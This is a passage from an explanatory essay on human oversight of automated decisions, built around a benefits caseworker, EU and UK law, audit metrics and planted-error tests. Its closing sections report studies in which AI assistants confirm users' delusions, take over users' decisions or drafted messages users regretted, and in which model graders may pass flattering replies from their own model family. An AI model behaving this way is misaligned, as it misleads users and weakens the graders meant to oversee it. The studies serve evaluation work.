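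Herrmann draws on two manufacturers that use software to predict equipment faults. In one, a German carmaker's chassis division, the software produced many false alarms during testing, and a plant operator had to inspect the equipment each time. Middle managers feared that operators would manipulate the software to reduce their own maintenance work, and considered letting only a few "key users" adjust it. Operators objected that the key users would be too far removed from the machines, and others worried that the key users would have too much to do. An alternative was to let the staff closest to the machines make provisional changes, which a team of operators, foremen and specialists would accept or reject.

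The benefits office could use a similar division. A caseworker would change the decision on a single claim on her own authority and record her reason in a sentence, while caseworkers and policy officers would decide together whether to change the software. The carmaker's worry about self-interest applies here too, because a caseworker might overturn refusals to avoid angry phone calls. A colleague could check for this by examining a sample of her decisions. The sample should include recommendations she accepted as well as those she rejected, because if only rejections were checked, agreeing with the software would always be safer for her.

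The department should also promise not to discipline anyone for a reasonable override that turns out to be wrong, though that promise may not be enough. The Supervisor's paper describes research by the EU's Joint Research Centre on hiring and lending decisions by 1,400 professionals. They were no more inclined to follow recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. So if a manager promises to support overrides but praises whoever closes the most files, caseworkers will probably pay more attention to the praise.

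Herrmann's evidence comes from interviews and group discussions, and several of the arrangements he describes were only proposals. He gives good reasons for supporting staff who challenge an AI, but doesn't show how many mistakes this would prevent.

### Training and practice without the system

Training should cover what the software does, where it fails, what the operator can do about it and what her review is for. The Supervisor's paper also recommends showing trainees real failures, and cites research in which direct experience of failures reduced automation bias. A department could give new caseworkers old claims in which the software counted wages twice, mixed with similar claims it assessed correctly. If trainees saw only its mistakes, they might learn to distrust it without learning to recognise when it is wrong.

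Airport security staff get regular practice through Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable intervals. The screener learns immediately whether she found them. The benefits office could insert fictional claims in the same way, as long as it kept them out of the payment system. This would give a caseworker practice in spotting mistakes, but she would still need separate practice in deciding claims from the original documents.

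Herrmann suggests using AI as a "sparring partner" for this purpose. The worker solves a problem first and then compares her solution with the AI's. A caseworker who did this with two claims a day, spending twenty minutes on each, would use about 8 per cent of an eight-hour day. The department should count that time as part of her workload, or she will probably skip the practice whenever the queue grows.

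### Reporting faults

A caseworker who corrects a claim helps that claimant, but the software may repeat the mistake. The pump manufacturer in Herrmann's other case passes on what its staff learn. When the AI reports an unusual reading, service technicians and data analysts investigate the cause together. If they understand it, they can add a rule to the ordinary monitoring software, which is easier to interpret than the AI. The data analysts also attend weekly meetings to improve the system.

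Herrmann recommends reconfiguring a system if people keep making the same correction. This requires someone to collect the corrections. Ten caseworkers who each see one case of double-counted wages a month might all think the problem is rare, while a shared record would show ten cases. Their reports should reach someone who can fix the calculation or stop the software assessing people who have changed jobs. That person should tell the caseworkers what was done about their reports, so they have a reason to report the next fault. Claimants should be able to report mistakes too, since they know facts about their own lives that the office can't see.

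### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU has written some of these conditions into its AI Act. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. It mainly concerns providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market. As the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page states, they must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must do what is "appropriate and proportionate" to enable overseers to meet several requirements. Overseers must be able to:

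- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk under the Act. In the benefits office, the vendor is the provider and the department is the deployer.

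These duties do not apply yet. Those for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the benefits software, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties now begin on 2 August 2028. The delay covers most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, which contains both articles, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

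### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

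The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations an incentive to add a person to the process. If a caseworker's click is enough to make a refusal a human decision, the claimant loses the article's protection even if nobody considered her claim.

The Court of Justice of the European Union made such avoidance harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the agency could deny making a decision, while the lender might not know enough to explain the score.

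By analogy, the benefits software might be making the decision if caseworkers rely heavily on its recommendations. But the case involved a credit score that one organisation supplied to another, and the court did not specify how much reliance counts as strong. It is also hard to tell from agreement alone how much people rely on a system. For example, an audit cited in the Supervisor's paper found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. The paper does not offer legal interpretation, but it advises organisations to presume a system is operating autonomously when people rely heavily on its recommendations.

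The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new test, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling, meaning automated analysis of matters such as a person's finances or health. The Act also allows organisations to automate a wider range of significant decisions than before, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data. They must still give people information about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

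The British test is better than checking whether someone clicked "approve", because a caseworker who approves every recommendation unread would probably fail it. But the Act doesn't set a minimum amount of time or attention for involvement to be meaningful. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

### What the laws leave out

The table compares these laws with what the caseworker needs.

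| What she needs | EU AI Act | GDPR and UK law |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the software | Providers must make this possible | At most implied |
| Power to change the result | Providers must let her override or stop the system | Implied when a claimant obtains human intervention |
| Training and authority | Deployers must choose people who have both | No explicit rule |
| Enough time for each claim | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
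| Protection after an honest override | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| Practice without the software | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| A way to report faults | Deployers must report risks, but need not give her a particular route | No explicit rule |

A court could interpret the "necessary support" in Article 26 to include time, and "authority" to include protection from retaliation. But a department could argue that a trained caseworker with an override button is enough, even if she has 200 claims a day. The article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight. EU whistleblowing law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but a caseworker who overrides a recommendation usually isn't reporting a breach. The requirement to keep her aware of automation bias is also weak, since she may know about the bias and still have no time to check the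 recommendations.

Regulators may struggle to enforce even the explicit duties. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective. An inspector can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that the caseworker has a training certificate, but will find it harder to tell whether the caseworker would notice a wrongful refusal.

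### Whether oversight duties only spread the blame

Critics suspect that organisations use oversight duties mainly to distribute liability. The vendor can require in its instructions that a qualified person check every recommendation. The department can then appoint a trained caseworker and record her name. If she approves a wrongful refusal, both organisations can produce documents showing that they did their part, and she appears to be the only one who failed. Ben Wagner, in the title of a 2019 article, describes people in this position as "liable, but not in control". Green adds that their presence can make faulty software seem acceptable.

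The Supervisor shares some of these concerns. When an operator misses an alert, the paper advises investigators to ask why she had so many alerts and whether her procedures were adequate, as well as why she didn't act. It also argues that organisations should reject systems that violate fundamental rights, because adding a human reviewer doesn't fix such systems.

There is still a good case for keeping the duties. Without Article 26, the AI Act would allow a department to give the role to someone with no training or authority. The software would remain if the duty were abolished, and people sometimes catch its mistakes, as child welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County did. Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the caseworker. A department that appoints a caseworker without the necessary authority or support therefore fails to meet its own duty, even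 if it puts her name on the letters.

The critics can reply that this helps only if someone can prove that the role was inadequate, but that is a reason to require better records. The Supervisor's paper describes proposals by Johann Laux to make organisations justify using a system and publish the results of tests of their human oversight. Lawmakers could also require them to record how many cases each reviewer handles and how long she spends on them. A department that expected one caseworker to review 200 claims in a day would then have to explain why, and showing that she had been trained would not be enough.

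## Testing whether a role gives a person real agency

Records of how many claims a caseworker handles can show that she had too little time to review them, but not whether she catches wrongful refusals when she does have time. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts two ways of finding out. An inspector can use a checklist, which might include whether anyone has warned the caseworker about automation bias, or researchers can observe people supervising a system and record whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. A checklist is easier to carry out, but an office can pass it even if its oversight doesn't work. Testing provides better evidence but takes time and expertise, and someone has to decide how often to repeat it, for example after each software update. The paper suggests testing wherever a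 checklist gives no clear answer, but for decisions as serious as refusals, a department should test even when the answer seems clear.

### What each measure misses

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, proposes measures at several levels, from an overseer's knowledge and workload to how well the AI performs with and without oversight. The list comes from a seminar discussion, so it includes no data on how well the measures work. The table compares measures a department could use to learn about an individual caseworker.

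| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Whether she ever departs from the software | Whether she is right to |
| Correctness of overrides | Whether her changes improve decisions | The errors she let through |
| Time per case | Whether a proper review was possible | What she did with the time |
| Planted errors | How many known mistakes she catches | Mistakes that nobody thought to plant |
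| Performance without the system | Whether she can still do the work herself | How she decides when the software is running |
| Changed recommendations | How far the software influences her | Whether that influence is good or bad |
| Her own report | Whether she feels able to act | Whether she is able to |

If a caseworker overturns three recommendations and is right each time, her overrides are 100 per cent correct, even if she missed 47 other errors. Time per case can mislead too, because a claim may stay open on her screen while she is at lunch. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an experiment on AI reviewers, measures effort by how many lines of a company's financial statement the reviewer looks up. An office could similarly record which documents the caseworker opens. This would identify the documents she can't have checked because she never opened them, though she might also open a payslip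 without reading it.

When AI drafts a letter, an office can also measure how much of the text a person changes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that this measure is common in research on AI-drafted replies to patients. It would be a poor guide to the caseworker's influence, because rewriting a greeting changes more text than correcting £1,800 to £900. The same review found that many clinicians felt less burdened with AI drafts, although measured time savings were inconsistent. The clinicians may have been right about the effort, but a manager could have been wrong to treat their answers as evidence of time saved.

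To measure how well the caseworker decides claims without the system, the department can give her a few each month with no summary or recommendation. If she knows these claims are a test, she may take more care than usual, so the result is better evidence of what she can do than of what she normally does.

### Planted errors and changed recommendations

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together they found 93. In the seven cases they all missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

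People may have the same weakness. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, says that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. A benefits department should therefore plant both kinds of error, for example by leaving a payslip out of one summary and counting it twice in another.

The test should include correct claims as well. Litvak didn't measure false positives, so a reviewer that objected to every sentence could have scored 100. *Counting the Bandages* avoids this problem because some of its drafts contain one wrong figure and others contain none. Testers should also try the test themselves. In *Counting the Bandages*, three company names contained a hidden formatting character, so the reviewer couldn't look those companies up. If the caseworker misses an error because a link to a payslip is broken, the result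 doesn't measure her judgement.

Planting errors is especially useful when real ones are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research in which 1.47 per cent of AI-written clinical summaries contained invented material. Someone who reviewed 1,000 of these summaries would encounter only about 15 errors of this kind. If she caught nine, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 80 per cent.

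When the AI is an agent, the person's role needs a different test. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing only its outputs. A tester could therefore make the agent read the wrong month's payslip and see whether the caseworker notices the mistake in the agent's record of its steps.

Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. A benefits department can reduce this uncertainty by planting mistakes copied from successful appeals, but will still miss the kinds of mistake that claimants don't appeal against.

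A department can also change the software's recommendation to see whether people's decisions change with it. Suppose it randomly divides its caseworkers into two groups and gives both the same 100 borderline claims from past years. In one group, every claim comes with a recommendation to refuse, and caseworkers refuse 70 on average. In the other, every claim comes with a recommendation to pay, and they refuse 30 on average. Apart from chance, the recommendation explains the 40-point difference, because the claims were the same.

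This test works even when people disagree about the right answers. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* notes that such disagreement makes it much harder to establish whether automation bias has unduly influenced a decision. The test can show that the advice influenced decisions, but not whether the influence was undue, since it is sensible to give some weight to advice that is usually right. A large difference between the groups is most worrying on claims that the documents plainly settle. The test also misses the effect of anything both groups saw, such as the summary, unless the department varies that too.

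### A worked audit

All the figures in this audit are invented. A caseworker decides 1,000 claims, spending about twenty minutes on each, so the audit covers just over eight weeks. Two experienced colleagues then decide every claim again from the original documents, without seeing the software's recommendation or her decision, and a third settles any disagreements. This would take the two colleagues about 670 hours, so a real department might have them check all of her overrides but only a sample of the recommendations she accepted. The results are as follows:

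1. The software is wrong about 50 claims and right about 950.
2. She corrects 30 of the 50 errors, which leaves 20.
3. She also overrides 95 of the 950 correct recommendations, which creates 95 new errors.
4. The office therefore makes 115 errors, compared with 50 if it had simply followed the software.

She catches 60 per cent of the wrong recommendations, so to break even she could spoil at most about 3.2 per cent of the correct ones. She fails the break-even rule because she spoils 10 per cent.

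Her catch rate is uncertain because it is estimated from only 50 errors. The Wilson method, a standard way of calculating the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a 95 per cent interval of about 46 to 72 per cent. With 200 errors, the interval would narrow to about 53 to 67 per cent, but the office would have to audit about 4,000 claims to find that many at this error rate. The share of correct recommendations that she spoils is more certain, at 8 to 12 per cent. Even if she catches 72 per cent of errors and spoils only 8 per cent of correct recommendations, her review makes the office less accurate.

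The department then redesigns the job. Her screen now shows payslips with overlapping dates side by side, and she learns the results of appeals every week. After another 1,000 claims, the department compares the two audits.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Software errors she corrected, out of 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Correct recommendations she spoiled, out of 950 | 95 | 19 |
| All overrides | 125 | 59 |
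| Share of overrides that were right | 24% | 68% |
| Errors after her review | 115 | 29 |

Errors are now well below the 50 the software would make alone. She is catching more errors, but her override rate has fallen from 12.5 to 5.9 per cent, so a manager who watched only that rate might think she had become more submissive.

Her catch rate has risen by 20 points, but with so few errors the true improvement could be from about 2 to 36 points. The redesign may not have caused it, since she had also gained experience and the later claims may have been easier. The department could better test the redesign's effect by randomly assigning claims to the old screen or the new one.

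The conclusion from the first audit can change if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose that all 50 of the software's errors are wrongful refusals, all 95 of hers are wrongful payments, and the department considers a wrongful refusal five times as bad as a wrongful payment. If each wrongful payment counts as one unit of harm, the software alone would cause 250 units. With her review, the 20 refusals she missed would add 100 units and the payments 95, so she would reduce the total to 195 even before the redesign.

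The department needs figures like these to plan how it uses its reviewers. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews in the American food assistance programme, and has to assume how often people correct the errors that AI flags. At an assumed rate of 60 per cent, 17 jurisdictions meet their target for payment errors if staff rely on AI review alone, and 24 meet it if staff also use ordinary review, which can find errors that the AI didn't flag. An audit of the benefits office should likewise cover claims without warnings.

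### Power, knowledge, self-control and intentions

A low error count doesn't show that the caseworker has agency, so the department should also check the four conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues. To check her power, an auditor can override the refusal of a fictional claim and see whether the letter changes. He should also find out what happened to her 59 real overrides. If her manager quietly reversed half of them, she has less power than she appears to have on screen. It also helps to write down who is supposed to act. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would be unclearly divided between two official overseers.

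Gaube and colleagues also divide monitoring into parts, which can help an auditor check her knowledge. For each of the ten errors she still missed, he can ask whether she had access to the evidence, whether she noticed it and whether she interpreted it correctly. If a payslip never reached the file, the department has to fix how it collects documents. If she saw the payslip but misread its dates, she may need training.

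A decline in her performance over the day may point to a problem with self-control. Suppose she catches 23 of the 25 errors she faces in the morning and 17 of the 25 she faces in the afternoon. With such small numbers, the difference could be chance, but the department should test whether shorter shifts help. Her intentions are harder to observe. If nearly all of her 19 wrong overrides closed a file that would otherwise have needed more work, she may be responding to a target for closed files. She may also have misunderstood a rule, so the auditor should ask her about the cases before drawing a conclusion.

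A role can improve accuracy without giving the person agency. Suppose the department had instead installed a second program that marks doubtful recommendations, and told the caseworker to override every one it marks. Errors might fall to the same 29, but she couldn't explain any of the changes, and she would also override a correct recommendation if the program marked it. The department shouldn't put her name on the letters, even if the system made fewer errors.

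A person can also have reasonable agency and still make avoidable mistakes. Before the redesign, the caseworker may have had the full record, twenty minutes for each claim and complete freedom to decide, but trusted her own reading of the rules too much. She would then have had reasonable agency, and the department could fairly hold her responsible for any of the 95 mistakes that a competent colleague would have avoided. It should still retrain her or let the software settle the questions she gets wrong.

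### Whether an AI assistant supports its user's agency

Many people use an AI assistant in their own lives, where no department designs the role or audits the results, so their agency depends heavily on how the assistant behaves. *HumanAgencyBench* tests this with 500 simulated messages for each of six behaviours. The language model GPT-4.1 wrote and selected the messages, and another model, o3, graded the replies of 25 models. A higher score means the assistant supported the user's agency more.

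| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | States an unusual value, such as a preference for palindromes, that conflicts with a conventional benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
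| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without being told the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the assistant to be, for example, a boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |

The grader starts each reply at ten points and deducts some for each fault. In one test, a student wants help understanding a statistical result but doesn't want it explained directly. One model asked guiding questions and suggested an experiment, and kept all ten points. Another explained the result outright and scored zero, losing seven points for giving the answer and more for other faults.

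Anthropic's models supported agency most overall, but had the lowest score for avoiding value manipulation (25.1 per cent). On important decisions, they averaged 59.5 per cent, compared with 17.8 per cent for xAI's models. When asked to make such a decision, a typical assistant expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Newer models sometimes scored lower. Three Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent for maintaining social boundaries, but the Claude 4 models scored 12 to 24 per cent. The latest models in the study date from 2025, so these scores may not apply to current assistants.

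The scores measure how an assistant replies to a single message, not what happens to the user afterwards. People can also reasonably disagree about which replies support agency. An experienced user may prefer a useful guess to a clarifying question. The researchers accept this and discourage developers from treating the scores as a leaderboard or a target.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

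*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead analyses 1.5 million real consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. The team includes researchers at Anthropic. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. This differs from a lack of agency, because someone can act effectively on a false belief.

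A transcript rarely reveals a user's values, so the study mainly measures the *potential* for disempowerment. There is potential for reality distortion when an assistant confirms a user's delusion, for value judgement distortion when the user hands over moral judgements, and for action distortion when she largely hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values. This potential isn't always harmful. Patients also depend on doctors for information and treatment, and may be better off for it.

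Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common severe kind, but it appeared in only 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about health, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened. They found that users had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and had taken actions that didn't fit their values in 0.018 per cent. For example, some users sent messages the assistant had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since many people who regret following advice never return to say so.

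The team examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Disempowerment potential became more common over that period, including within the riskiest subjects. The cause is unclear because both the assistant and the people who gave ratings may have changed.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval was also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but not when they had acted against their values, probably because many already regretted doing so. User approval is therefore a poor measure of whether an assistant supports users' agency, much as the caseworker's feeling of control does not reliably show what she can change.

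### When models do the grading

Sharma and colleagues had one Claude model screen 1.5 million conversations and another rate those that remained. They compared some of the ratings with people's, and more than 95 per cent were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels. It counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement, although the rates for severe cases depend on telling the two apart. The grader was also supposed to find users who treated the AI as an authority, but it mistakenly flagged some who made the AI call *them* "Master".

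Even a small error rate matters when a grader looks for something rare. Suppose that 76 of 100,000 conversations are severe, and that a grader finds all of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag about 176 conversations, more than half of them wrongly.

*HumanAgencyBench* provides more evidence about its grader. Three other models regraded most of the replies and ranked the assistants in nearly the same order. The researchers also had 468 people rate 900 replies, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The grader's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the other raters was 0.32.

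This shows that the model agreed with the group more than a typical member did, but not that it was right. Low agreement among people may mean that they rushed, or that they disagree about what agency is. If they disagree about what agency is, a consistent grader is applying one side's view. The researchers tended to side with the model when they examined its disagreements with the human raters, but this is weak evidence that the model was right, because they had developed the scoring rules it was following.

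Several models can also miss the same errors. In Litvak's test, combining the AI reviewers raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93, but none of them noticed the seven omissions. Graders may also miss what an assistant failed to mention, such as an option the user would have preferred. The risk may be greater when Claude models grade conversations with Claude, because a model that finds a flattering reply reasonable when writing it may do the same when grading.

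Researchers could test a grader the same way they would test a caseworker, by mixing in conversations whose severity human experts have already agreed on. These would include some with important omissions and many that are harmless. Researchers could then report how many bad conversations the grader catches and how many harmless ones it flags. They should also have people read a random sample of the conversations the grader passed.
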